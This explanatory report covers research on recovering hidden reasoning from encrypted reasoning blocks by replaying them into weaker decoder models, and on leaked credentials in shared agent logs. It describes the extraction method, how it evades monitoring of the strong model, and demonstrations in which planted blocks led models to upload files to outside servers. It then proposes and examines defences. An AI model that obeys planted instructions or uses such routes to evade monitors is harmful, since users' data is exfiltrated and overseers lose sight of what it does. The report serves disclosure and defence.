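The decoders succeeded because providers do not protect all their models equally. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and also filter the models' inputs and outputs, so an attacker who asks such a model directly has to get past both defences. The cheaper models, which providers optimise for cost and speed, often lack safeguards this strong.

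The effect of compatibility on this difference can be put as a formula. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of models that can use the traces of model *s*, including *s* itself, and let *d*(*m*) be the effort it takes to make model *m* repeat a trace. An attacker who can choose freely among these models will choose the easiest, so the effort it takes to recover the reasoning of *s* is

*E*(*s*) = min { *d*(*m*) : *m* in *R*(*s*) }.

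For Opus 4.8 in July 2026, *R*(*s*) included Haiku 4.5. Training Opus 4.8 to refuse every request for its reasoning would not have increased *E*(*s*), because the attacker never had to ask Opus 4.8. For Fable 5, *R*(*s*) contained only Fable 5, so an attacker had to overcome that model's safeguards. The fidelity test includes no traces from Fable 5.

This also means that a provider can weaken the protection of an old model by releasing a new one, because adding a model to *R*(*s*) can lower *E*(*s*) but never raise it. A new, cheap model that can use old blocks may expose reasoning from long before its release, including reasoning in blocks that customers have stored or published. Keeping an old model in service carries a similar risk if it can use newer models' blocks and the provider no longer updates its safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to pay close attention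 to their least capable and oldest models.

The formula leaves out the decoder's ability to copy a long text accurately. The model that is easiest to persuade may be too weak to do this. In practice the requirement was easy to meet, since copying reasoning takes much less ability than solving the problem. Haiku 4.5 could transcribe thousands of tokens of Opus 4.8's reasoning on contest problems.

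The researchers' experience with different decoders fits this account. With Haiku 4.5, one fixed request worked for all the Claude traces in the fidelity test. GPT-5.6 Luna was more capable and had safeguards against distillation, and the researchers had to vary their requests and try repeatedly. OpenAI's reasoning was therefore somewhat better protected than Anthropic's, except for Fable 5's. But the extra protection only made extraction more laborious. The median ratio for OpenAI's models was still 1.00.

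The choice of decoder probably also explains much of the difference between these results and Green's. Green's published example used GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and Green's extraction attempts involved secrets that the models were told to protect. Panfilov and colleagues looked for the most compliant model available and gave it traces from ordinary problems.

Using a weaker decoder also hides the extraction from anyone who monitors only the strong model. The strong model receives an ordinary programming question and answers it, and only the requests to the weaker model look unusual.

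### Disclosure and the August fixes

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026. Before publishing, they gave full technical details to the affected providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets where they had found some of the logs. The companies took this report more seriously than Green's, which had shown only that a number sometimes leaked. Panfilov and colleagues had shown that a stranger could recover working passwords. Every model provider acknowledged their report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards.

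Public descriptions of the fixes are incomplete and do not quite agree. According to the Snyk article, providers largely solved the problem by adding a hash of session-specific information to the block, so that it is valid only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. Google appears not to have described its fix publicly.

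Snyk's description is too general for Claude. According to Anthropic's guide as of September 2026, Fable 5.1 can use blocks from several other models, so blocks are not restricted to the model that wrote them. The server does check whether anything before the block has changed, but it enforces this by default only for accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. For older accounts, customers have to turn on enforcement in the request. The check does not apply to Claude models from before Fable 5.1, which are the ones whose traces the researchers had recovered. Since the attack on those models had already stopped working, Anthropic must have used some other measure, perhaps a tighter limit on which models can use their blocks or better safeguards on Haiku 4.5.

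As of August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce the fidelity results with the attacks they had described, because of changes providers made after the disclosure. They did not claim that every route to the reasoning was closed. By October, the security company Xint had extracted raw traces from OpenAI's models through a flaw in compaction, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

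## Personal data, credentials and planted instructions in shared logs

The August fixes changed the providers' servers, but customers had already published agent logs containing encrypted reasoning blocks. Developers post such logs so that others can check a result, diagnose a fault or continue the work. The harm depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and agents often handle passwords, customer records and other confidential data.

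### How private data enters a trace

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often models copy private data into their reasoning. They tested 13 open-weight models, eight of them reasoning models, because anyone can read these models' traces in full.

The main test used 20 invented people, each described by 26 facts such as age, address, medication and favourite food. Every prompt gave the model one person's full profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a request for one of the facts. The model had to decide whether the task justified sharing it. Combining the 20 people, 26 facts and eight kinds of task gave 4,160 prompts. The reasoning models were instructed to keep personal details out of their reasoning as well as their answers, and to write placeholders instead. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then searched the reasoning and answers for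 details from the profiles.

The reasoning models rarely used the placeholders. Seven of the eight used them in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, which used them most, did so in 5%. Despite the explicit instruction, at least one real detail appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in close to half for six of the eight. A trace with neither a placeholder nor a real detail also keeps the data private, and more than 40% of traces from those six models were of this kind, so Green and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that most models follow the instruction less than 1% of the time.

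To find out why the traces leaked personal data, the researchers labelled 100 leaking traces by hand. In about three quarters of the leaks, the model simply recalled a fact. For example, when asked for a user's age, it wrote the age down while considering whether to reveal it. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. In another 16.5% of the leaks, the model recalled several facts at once in the same way.

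When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12. A developer who reads only the visible log would see the improvement in the answers but not the increase in traces with private data.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced every personal detail in the reasoning with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. This made the answers slightly more private, by 3 points on average, but the models shared the facts they should have shared 8 points less often. The models also carried on reasoning in their answers in 5.55% of outputs, on average, so the traces were not safely separate from the answers.

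These were short questions about invented people, and the models are now old. More recent tests found similar results, at least for small and medium-sized models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of open-weight models and found that between 3% and 49% of complete replies had protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies exposed protected information in the answer, the reasoning or both. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also reports that reasoning increases leakage despite such an instruction, and that no automatic filter worked best for every model.

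Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*. Instructions alone substantially reduced the personal data in the strongest models' reasoning, with little loss of quality, but weaker models needed further training. This may explain why instructions failed on models like Qwen3 8B, and it suggests that the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do better. But a coding agent has more reason to write down a secret than a model deciding whether to mention someone's age. If a program connects to the wrong database, the agent may have to compare two database addresses, which often contain passwords.

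A trace can also contain private facts that nobody gave to the model. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) covers agents that gather harmless pieces of information from several tools and infer something sensitive from the combination. In some runs, the trace contained the sensitive conclusion but the final answer did not.

### Why cleaning a log does not reach the blocks

Before publishing a log, a careful developer searches it for names, passwords and keys and replaces them. The search cannot detect them inside an encrypted block, and removing part of a block invalidates it, so the developer must either keep the whole block or delete it.

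Asking the agent to remove secrets can make things worse, because it first lists them in its reasoning, which the software saves to the same log in a new encrypted block. In one case that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a project for publication on GitHub and listed in its reasoning the API keys it needed to remove. In another, a user had pasted a key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, then added a note not to repeat it in the reply. The log now contained the key twice, but the user could find only one copy. Running an ordinary search program outside the conversation avoids this problem because it creates no reasoning.

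### The scan of public logs

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face with reasoning blocks still in them. They replayed the blocks into weaker models and recovered 315,320 traces, 237,209 from OpenAI's models and 78,111 from Claude. The collection also included sessions from Google's Gemini, but none of the decoded blocks came from those sessions, so the results don't cover Gemini users.

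There were too many traces to read by hand, so the researchers used language models as judges, in two stages. In the first, Haiku 4.5 listed and categorised everything in a trace that might be sensitive. This stage was deliberately overcautious, flagging 27,165 blocks (8.6%), and many of the 76,778 items in them were harmless, such as dummy keys, test data, or the name of a setting without its value. In the second stage, another judge used each item's form to decide whether it was real. An API key had to match a known format and look random, and a password had to belong to a particular service or device.

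The second judge examined 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found a real item in 1,028. That is 0.3% of all the decoded blocks, but because a session contains many blocks, 328 sessions (4.9%) had at least one such block. Affected sessions averaged about three. A likely reason is that agents keep using a password after finding it.

The totals could be too high or too low. Panfilov and colleagues instructed the second judge to count doubtful items as real and to ignore any sign that a key had been revoked, so some of the counted keys may no longer have worked. They do not explain why the judge examined only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks. If the other 20,215 contained real secrets, the totals are too low. They also do not report checking the judges against human labels. They worked in an isolated environment and report that they deleted the recovered secrets after counting them.

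### Real users and invented ones

The paper gives several totals, which differ in whether they include benchmarks and a small "other" category. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing agents, and some include an invented customer with a full set of personal details. The appendix has the figures needed to compare the totals. Every total counts distinct items, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once.

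| Kind of item | All sessions | Real users' sessions | Real users' sessions, in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials in the paper's abstract therefore include items from benchmark runs, as does the total of 912, which is the sum of the first three rows. The paper presents the total as rising from 704 to 912 when benchmarks are added, but the 704 includes the "other" items and the 912 does not. With "other" items included in both totals, the rise is from 704 to 941.

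The 126 credentials from real users were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The personal data consisted of 130 names, 36 postal addresses, 30 email addresses, 4 phone numbers, 3 dates of birth and one government identity number. Some of this data was about people who had probably never used the agent. For example, one trace from Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists several people by name next to hairdressing services and prices.

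The 351 technical identifiers are less alarming than they first appear, because 279 of them are file paths. A path can reveal a user name or the name of a secret project, but most reveal little. The second judge was instructed to reject file paths, but some may have survived because it had to keep a whole group of values if any one of them was real. Without file paths, the total for real users falls from 704 to 425.

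Excluding benchmark sessions removes 44% of the personal data but only 31% of the credentials. The best-known invented customer, Alex Green, comes from ClawBench, a benchmark of everyday online tasks such as booking a flight. Green has an address, a passport, a date of birth and a payment card, and the agents repeated these details in their reasoning. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark sessions, as did six of the seven government identity numbers. An illustration in the Snyk article shows a passport and a payment card alongside leaked access keys, which could make readers think the scan exposed real people's cards.

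The separation is not perfect. Panfilov and colleagues note that the excluded sessions may contain real secrets belonging to whoever ran the benchmark. The sessions that were kept may also contain invented data, since developers testing a program often make up names and addresses that look real to a judge.

### What was missing from the visible chat

Of the 704 items from real users, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same log, so anyone could have copied them without decrypting anything. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks, and included 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. The leak from the blocks is therefore much smaller than the headline figures, though a single working key can cause serious damage.

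Panfilov and colleagues argue that the 9% is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. They are right, and this is the better argument for taking the problem seriously. The most careful developers were the ones with a false sense of security, while those who took no care had already published their keys in plain text.

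The researchers offer two explanations for the 64 items. The user may have removed them from the visible text before publishing the log, or the model may have drawn them from its memory, the notes that some agents keep between sessions. One recovered trace from Claude Opus 4.7 partly supports the second explanation. It contains a database server's network address, described as coming from memory. A user cleaning that session's log might not have thought to look for an address from an earlier one.

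A third possibility is that the decoding model made transcription errors. The researchers counted an item as missing if it appeared nowhere else in the log, so a key decoded with one wrong character would count as missing even though the correct key was there. Of the 64 items, 24 are file paths, which are long and easy to get slightly wrong. The true number of items found only in the reasoning may therefore be lower than 64.

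Companies' private logs probably contain more sensitive data than public ones, as the researchers assume, because people who intend to publish a session have some reason to keep such data out of it. A recent break-in at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, shows how valuable agent logs can be to an attacker. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models. Foma (2026), in a note on the incident, writes that the attacker used the key to copy agent logs that the two companies shared for training models. Credentials remained in the logs of fewer than 0.01% of customers, but the attacker used them to reach Cursor's internal systems and put a malicious extension on its marketplace. Foma attributes none of this to encrypted reasoning,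 so the incident is evidence about the value of agent logs in general.

### Instructions planted in a shared block

A shared log can also harm the person who downloads it. Long agent runs are expensive to repeat, so researchers and developers sometimes continue a published run, reusing its reasoning blocks. If one of those blocks contains an attacker's instruction, the server decrypts the block and the model treats the instruction as its own conclusion.

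Planting an instruction in an encrypted reasoning block is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user can usually inspect such material, but neither the user nor any software that scans the conversation can read the encrypted block. Authenticated encryption stops an attacker from writing a block by hand, but it does not help if one of the provider's own models wrote the harmful reasoning, because the resulting block is genuine.

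Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the danger twice. In the simpler case, they took a block in which OpenAI's o4-mini had accepted an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server, and placed it in an unrelated conversation with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They then asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to that server. In the other case, they planted a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 in the log of a long research task and had Claude Opus 4.7 continue the task. Following the instructions in the block, Opus 4.7 kept notes on its research methods and uploaded them after every change.

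These are proofs of concept, and the researchers give no success rate, so we don't know how often a model would ignore such an instruction. Their scan looked for private data rather than planted instructions, so we also don't know whether anyone has tried this in practice. They write that the attack leaves "no plaintext artifacts for monitors to catch", but this is true only of the instruction. The upload command is in the script the user receives, where a careful reader could notice it. An agent that sends files to an unknown server also produces network traffic that a company can block. The danger is greatest in long runs, where an agent issues hundreds of commands that nobody reads.

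Until a provider checks that each reasoning block came from the requesting account, the safest course is to delete the blocks from a downloaded log before continuing it, although the model then loses its earlier reasoning.

### Remedies for data already published

#### Removing the blocks

In their paper, Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all reasoning blocks and other unreadable reasoning fields from a log before release if the agent had access to anything private. In the Snyk article, they drop the condition and call removal the only remedy, since users cannot clean a block. The unconditional rule is better, because a developer may not know everything that an agent read, and may know even less about what it remembered or inferred. Human readers cannot use the blocks anyway, so removing them only affects someone who wants to resume the session. The session's owner can keep a private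 copy for that purpose, but it needs the same protection as a file of passwords.

Removing a block from a log is less effective once the log is public. On GitHub, the deleted block usually remains in the project's earlier versions, and other people may have copied the whole log. The researchers' own collection shows that a stranger can easily gather thousands of these logs.

Removing the blocks also leaves any secrets in the plain text, and secrets can appear in files other than the conversation logs. Foma describes a fault in the export function of Hermes, an open-source agent. The function left out obvious files, such as settings and session transcripts, but included records of failed requests that contained readable access tokens. Foma found seven such records on one machine, each with a working token. Foma prefers to remove secrets before the software writes a record. That would work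 for Hermes' error records, but the customer's software cannot do it for reasoning, because the provider encrypts the reasoning before sending it.

#### Replacing what leaked

Anyone who has published a log with reasoning blocks should assume, even after the August fixes, that strangers have read them. At the end of May 2026, Matthew Green publicly described replaying blocks across accounts. Anyone who decoded a log before the fixes still has the text, even if the log has since been deleted.

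The owner of an API key, token or password can cancel it and issue another, but cannot open the blocks to find out which credentials they contain. It is therefore prudent to replace every credential the agent could have read, including those in its memory and in configuration files it opened, as well as those visible in the chat. This may take an hour for a small project, but it is a substantial job for a company whose agents have access to production systems.

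Personal data has no such remedy, because the people whose names and addresses were in the traces cannot reasonably change them. The developer who published a log may not know that it contained personal data. For the 204 pieces of personal data in real users' sessions, the most anyone can do is stop further copies from being read.

#### Retiring old keys

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers do this by replacing all the encryption keys they used before the fixes and refusing to decrypt any block made with the old keys. Every old block then becomes unreadable, including the copies that strangers have downloaded. Users cannot do this themselves, and new checks on accounts or conversations cannot do it either, because the old blocks contain no account or conversation details to check. The researchers describe the result as permanent, but the provider could later reverse its refusal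 unless it destroys the old keys.

The drawback is that the server would reject stored reasoning from old sessions, for example if a company paused an agent in June and tried to resume it in October.

To reduce disruption, the researchers suggest that providers accept both old and new blocks for a limited time, then reject all old ones. During the transition, customers could submit stored conversations and have the provider reissue the blocks in the new format, after checking that the requesting account owned the session. But strangers can also submit old blocks while the server still accepts them, so a longer transition helps attackers as well as customers. Ownership is also hard to check, because an old block does not identify its owner. The provider would need its own records of past sessions, which it has promised not to keep for customers with zero data retention. Those customers depend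 most on stored blocks and could have the most trouble proving that the blocks are theirs.

A narrower measure would avoid some of this disruption. Panfilov and colleagues also propose that providers revoke individual blocks when they detect suspicious replays. A provider could apply the same idea to published logs by collecting the blocks in them and refusing to decrypt those blocks. A list of 32-byte hashes for all 315,320 blocks from the scan would take up only about 10 megabytes. But this would protect only the logs that the provider had found, and would miss blocks stolen from a private system or copied from a page before its owner took it down. Retiring the keys covers those as well. Neither the paper nor the Snyk article reports whether any provider has done so.

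## Per-user keys and other ways to bind a block to its context

Retiring the old keys protects already published logs, but new blocks also need a safer design. In early 2026, a server checked that the provider had made a block and that nobody had altered it. Context binding also checks where a block is used, so that the block works only for a given user, conversation, position or model.

One example is enough to compare the designs. Alice asks a strong model to repair a program. The server returns an answer and an encrypted reasoning block, and Alice later publishes the log. The provider then receives the block in four different requests:

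1. Bob downloads the log and sends the complete conversation, including the block, from his own account.
2. Alice sends the block in a new conversation about something else.
3. Alice sends the original conversation, including the block, to a weaker model.
4. Alice sends the original conversation, including the block, to the original model, with a new message at the end.

The last request is normal use of the API, so a workable defence has to allow it. Each of the other requests differs from it in only one respect, either the account, the conversation or the model.

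### An account identifier or a separate key

Panfilov and colleagues regard an account identifier in the associated data as the simplest and cheapest fix. The server encrypted the block with Alice's identifier as *A*, so decryption fails when Bob's takes its place:

Dec(*K*, *N*, Bob, *C*, *T*) = error

The check needs no stored conversation, because every API request carries the caller's credentials.

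The provider could instead encrypt each account's blocks under a separate key. Writing *K*(*u*) for the key of account *u*, the server picks *K*(Bob) for Bob's request, and decryption fails because Alice's block needs *K*(Alice):

Dec(*K*(Bob), *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) = error

The provider can compute each user's key when it needs it, as *K*(*u*) = *F*(*M*, *u*), instead of storing millions of keys in a database. Here *M* is a master key, *u* is the user's identifier, and *F* is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and a label into a new key that nobody can predict without the secret.

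Both designs reject Bob's request and accept all of Alice's. They differ when a key leaks. If all customers share one key, a thief who gets it can decrypt everyone's blocks. The thief can also forge blocks in anyone's name, because account identifiers aren't secret. With separate keys, a thief who gets *K*(Alice) can decrypt and forge only Alice's blocks.

The benefit of separate keys depends on which key leaks. An intruder on one server might find the keys of the accounts that server had handled in the past hour, which is a limited loss. An intruder who finds *M* can compute every key, so separate keys then give no more protection than a shared one. They therefore help only if the provider keeps *M* on a better-protected system and gives the ordinary servers only derived keys.

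Derivation also complicates deletion, because a provider that destroys *K*(Alice) but keeps *M* can compute *K*(Alice) again. To make Alice's old blocks permanently unreadable, the provider has to either mix a random value for her account into the derivation and later destroy both that value and the key, or generate her key at random and later destroy it.

A provider can use both methods together. The identifier is more urgent, since it stops strangers from reading published logs and adds almost no overhead. Separate keys limit the damage if someone breaks in.

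### What counts as an account

Panfilov and colleagues write that the identifier prevents attacks between users "entirely". This is true as long as Bob has only his own credentials. If Alice's log also contains her API key for the same provider, Bob can send the request as Alice, and neither an identifier nor a per-user key will stop him.

A company might also use one API account to run a chat application for thousands of people, whom the provider would see as a single customer. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green warns the makers of such applications to stop users from inserting their own reasoning blocks into the conversation, since this could make the model behave unpredictably. An application could send the provider an identifier for each user to include in the associated data, but the provider would have to trust the application to send the correct one.

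Binding blocks to an account also keeps out a block planted by a stranger, along with the instructions it contains. But it prevents a researcher from continuing a colleague's published run with its reasoning intact, unless they use the same account.

Such a check can make honest customers' requests fail, as happened in February 2026 to users of LiteLLM, software that spreads a company's requests over several model deployments, for example in different regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that a customer's first request would succeed, but a later request that sent back a reasoning block failed if LiteLLM routed it to a deployment belonging to a different organisation from the first. If a router chooses at random among *N* deployments, each belonging to a different organisation, a follow-up request reaches the right one with probability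 1/*N*. With four deployments, three in four follow-ups fail on average.

Kankute and colleagues had LiteLLM label each block with the deployment it came from, send it back there, and remove the label before the block reached the provider. Sending all of a customer's traffic to one of *N* deployments would have cut the customer's usable quota to 1/*N*. The first version missed streamed responses, such as those in Codex, and needed a second fix in March. LiteLLM had to do this work even though its customers were entitled to use the blocks.

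Kankute and colleagues attribute the failures to each organisation having its own key. The error message, "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization", points to a different design. Decryption with the wrong key would normally show only that the tag was invalid. To report a mismatch between organisations, the server must have read an identifier from the block and compared it with the caller's.

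This check is hard to reconcile with later results. In May, Green replayed blocks between OpenAI accounts, and in July, Panfilov and colleagues decoded many thousands of strangers' OpenAI blocks. Perhaps the check covered only some traffic, such as models on Azure, or OpenAI had relaxed it by then. Either way, OpenAI's systems could evidently compare organisations several months before the attack, so the obstacle was not technical.

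### Tying a block to its conversation

The server can easily verify Alice's account from her credentials, but it is harder to verify which conversation a request belongs to. In stateless mode, the server keeps no record of the conversation, so it must rely on Alice's software to identify the session. The software can send the same session identifier with a different conversation.

The conversation itself is better evidence of where a block belongs. When the server creates a block, it can hash everything that came before and include the hash in the associated data. When Alice returns the conversation, the server hashes what she sent before the block. If an earlier message has changed, the hashes differ and decryption fails. This also fixes the block's position, because moving the block changes what precedes it. The provider doesn't need to store anything for this check, since Alice sends all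 the necessary text.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models work in roughly this way. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the API ties reasoning to the history that produced it and discards any reasoning that follows a changed message. The request still goes through, but the model runs without the discarded reasoning. This is less disruptive than the error that LiteLLM's customers received, though a developer may not notice that the reasoning is missing.

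A hash of the conversation does not stop Bob by itself, because the published log contains the complete conversation and he can send exactly what Alice would have sent. The hash offers more protection if Alice has removed sensitive details from the log. If she has replaced a password in the visible text, Bob's copy no longer matches the hash, and the server will reject the block unless he can restore the original wording. A provider shouldn't depend on this, and needs to check the account as well.

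### The hash chain

The appendix on defences by Panfilov and colleagues combines the account and the conversation in one formula. It avoids hashing the complete history, because that would interfere with shortening or branching a conversation, and links each block only to its session and its immediate predecessor:

τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
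| *n* | The number of a block in the session |
| H | A hash function |
| ∥ | Joining two pieces of data end to end |
| user_id | The account that produced the block |
| session_id | The conversation that produced the block |
| τₙ | According to the accompanying text, the reasoning in block *n* |
| τₙ₊₁ | The resulting hash, which goes into the associated data of the next block |
| salt₁, salt₂ | Extra values mixed into the outer and inner hash. The paper does not define them, but salts are usually random values that make it harder to test guesses against a hash |

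The symbol τ stands for reasoning on the right and for a hash on the left. If it meant a hash throughout, no reasoning would enter the chain. Each value would depend only on the identifiers, the salts and a starting value, making it little more than a serial number.

Separate symbols make the formula clearer. Let *r*ₙ be the reasoning in block *n*, and *a*ₙ the hash in that block's associated data. Then

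*a*ₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(*r*ₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁).

To check a returned conversation, the server decrypts block *n* to obtain *r*ₙ, computes *a*ₙ₊₁ and uses it to decrypt block *n* + 1. If Alice has removed or replaced block *n*, *a*ₙ₊₁ changes and the server can't decrypt block *n* + 1.

Even this may not be quite what Panfilov and colleagues intend. They write that removing a block would force the provider to recompute every later hash. With the formula above, only the next hash would change, because *a*ₙ₊₁ depends on *r*ₙ but not on *a*ₙ. A chain in which every later hash depends on every earlier block would need *a*ₙ in the inner hash as well:

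*a*ₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(*r*ₙ ∥ *a*ₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

A more serious omission is that the formula has no term for the user's messages, although the researchers describe the chain as binding the user's turns as well as the reasoning. Somebody could keep the blocks in order and rewrite all the visible text around them without changing any of the hashes. The first block in a session also has no predecessor, so only the two identifiers protect it. Alice's original conversation has only one block, so if she reuses its session identifier in a new conversation, the chain provides no other check.

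Elsewhere in the paper, Panfilov and colleagues recommend including the exact prompt and the preceding conversation in the authentication tag, which would solve both problems. A provider that implemented only the formula would have a weaker check than the one OpenAI has since introduced.

### Tying a block to its model

None of this prevents Alice from sending her own unaltered conversation to a weaker model. The chain leaves out the model so that customers can switch to a cheaper one during a conversation. Panfilov and colleagues propose a separate check, in which the server rejects any block from a different model version than the one requested.

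OpenAI used to bind each reasoning block to a model. In *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a programmer who switched between two reasoning models reports an error message limiting reasoning items to "the same model that generated them". In the compatibility tests of July 2026, the older models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini could still use only their own blocks, whereas the three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all the models. The newer models no longer had the restriction, which would have prevented a different model from serving as the decoder.

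Strict isolation is easy to implement, since the server can put the model's name in the associated data when it encrypts a block and supply the requested model's name when it decrypts. But when a conversation changes models, including when the provider reroutes a request, the new model can't use the earlier model's blocks. Blocks also become useless once the provider withdraws the model that produced them.

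A one-way rule, under which stronger models can read the blocks of weaker ones but not the reverse, causes less disruption. Anthropic had such a rule for Fable 5 in July, and according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now prevents older, less protected model families from reading the reasoning of newer ones. The block must carry its source model's name, protected by the tag, and the server checks whether the requested model may read it. The rule keeps models that are easy to extract reasoning from out of *R*(*s*), the set of models that can use the traces of model *s*. It works only if the provider ranks its models by how well they resist extraction, which need not match their age or ability.

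### What each defence rejects

In the table, "rejects" means that the model never reads the block, whether the server returns an error or silently removes it.

| Defence | Bob, copied conversation | Alice, new conversation | Alice, weaker model | Alice, original model and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication tag alone | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Account identifier | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
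| Per-user key | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hash of the preceding conversation | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hash chain, as in the formula | Rejects | Rejects only if the server can tell the sessions apart | Accepts | Accepts |
| Model isolation | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Account, conversation and model checks together | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
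| Ban on accepting a block twice | Rejects after first use | Rejects after first use | Rejects after first use | Rejects after first use |

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that replaying an entire conversation in order gets past the chain. They argue that requiring the whole session instead of a single block raises the cost enough to prevent large-scale extraction. That is plausible for an agent's session with dozens of blocks, but less so for the start-up that wants to train a model on several thousand programming questions. The start-up can ask each question in a separate conversation, so each session consists of one question, one block and one answer, all of which it already has. The model check is therefore a stronger defence against this customer than the chain.

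### Four properties and a tree

The researchers list four properties that a practical scheme could have:

- **P1, ordinality.** If block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first. Blocks in between may be missing.
- **P2, full integrity.** The server can verify that each block directly follows the one before it, with nothing missing.
- **P3, leak monitoring.** The provider continually compares text that people publish or report with decoded reasoning that reaches it through abuse reports and customer support. It can then flag the accounts responsible for a leak.
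- **P4, non-replayability.** The server never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or in any other.

P2 conflicts with compaction, because a shortened conversation has lost some of its blocks. The researchers therefore guarantee only P1 everywhere, and provide P2 for unbroken stretches of the remaining blocks. For this they use a Merkle tree, which allows single items in a list to be checked against one short value that represents the whole list.

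Suppose that a session has four blocks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The provider hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ∥ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ∥ *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂ ∥ *h*₃₄)

The provider keeps only the root. To show that block 3 belongs in the third position, Alice's software sends the block, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The server computes *h*₃ from the block, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the root. A different block, or the same block in another position, would give a different result. The proof stays short even in long sessions, taking at most six hashes for 47 blocks, or 192 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

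If compaction removes blocks 1 and 2, *h*₁₂ can stand in for them. The server can still verify that block 4 follows block 3 and that both come after the deleted blocks, without seeing the deleted reasoning again.

The provider may not need to store the root, although the researchers propose that it should. It could instead send the root to Alice with an authentication tag and have her return both. The server then couldn't distinguish the latest root from an earlier one, but an earlier root only describes an earlier stage of Alice's conversation, and she can go back to that stage anyway if the provider allows branching.

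### Ordinary conversations

#### Branching

Developers often return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else. Checks on the preceding text allow this because the text before the branch is unchanged, so its blocks remain valid. Any later reasoning would belong to the abandoned branch. The chain also allows branching, because two blocks can have the same predecessor. O'Shei describes OpenAI's version as binding reasoning to a tree of earlier messages, which suggests that the company allowed for branches.

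#### Compaction

The full-history check causes most trouble when a conversation is shortened. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT-6.2 discards later reasoning if the customer's software replaces old messages with a summary, cuts down a tool's output or changes certain settings midway. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. Many agents routinely make these changes to keep long conversations affordable.

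OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation and leave the rest unchanged. Developers who need to shorten a conversation can use its compaction function, which preserves the reasoning that follows. OpenAI can do this because it knows the shortened record is genuine and can bind later blocks to it. It has no such assurance about a customer's summary, which could contain anything.

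The disadvantage is that customers lose control over what the model remembers. The compaction record also becomes another encrypted object that needs all the same checks. The flaw Mascellino reported in October was in compaction, so protecting only the reasoning blocks is not enough.

#### Changing accounts

Some customers have good reasons to move work between accounts. The programmer who opened *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* wanted to switch projects partway through a conversation. This would work if blocks were bound to an organisation that contained both projects, but not if they were bound to a single project. Binding to an organisation is more convenient, but it lets anyone in the organisation submit a colleague's block. That hardly matters for a small company, but a hospital or a bank may prefer binding to a project.

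#### Sending a block again

Taken literally, P4's ban on reuse would break stateless conversations, in which the customer's software sends back the earlier blocks with every request. Alice's first block goes back with her second message and again with her third. The server would accept it the first time and reject it the second, so the model would lose that reasoning. The ban would also break branching, which the researchers say their design supports, and the common practice of repeating a request after a network failure.

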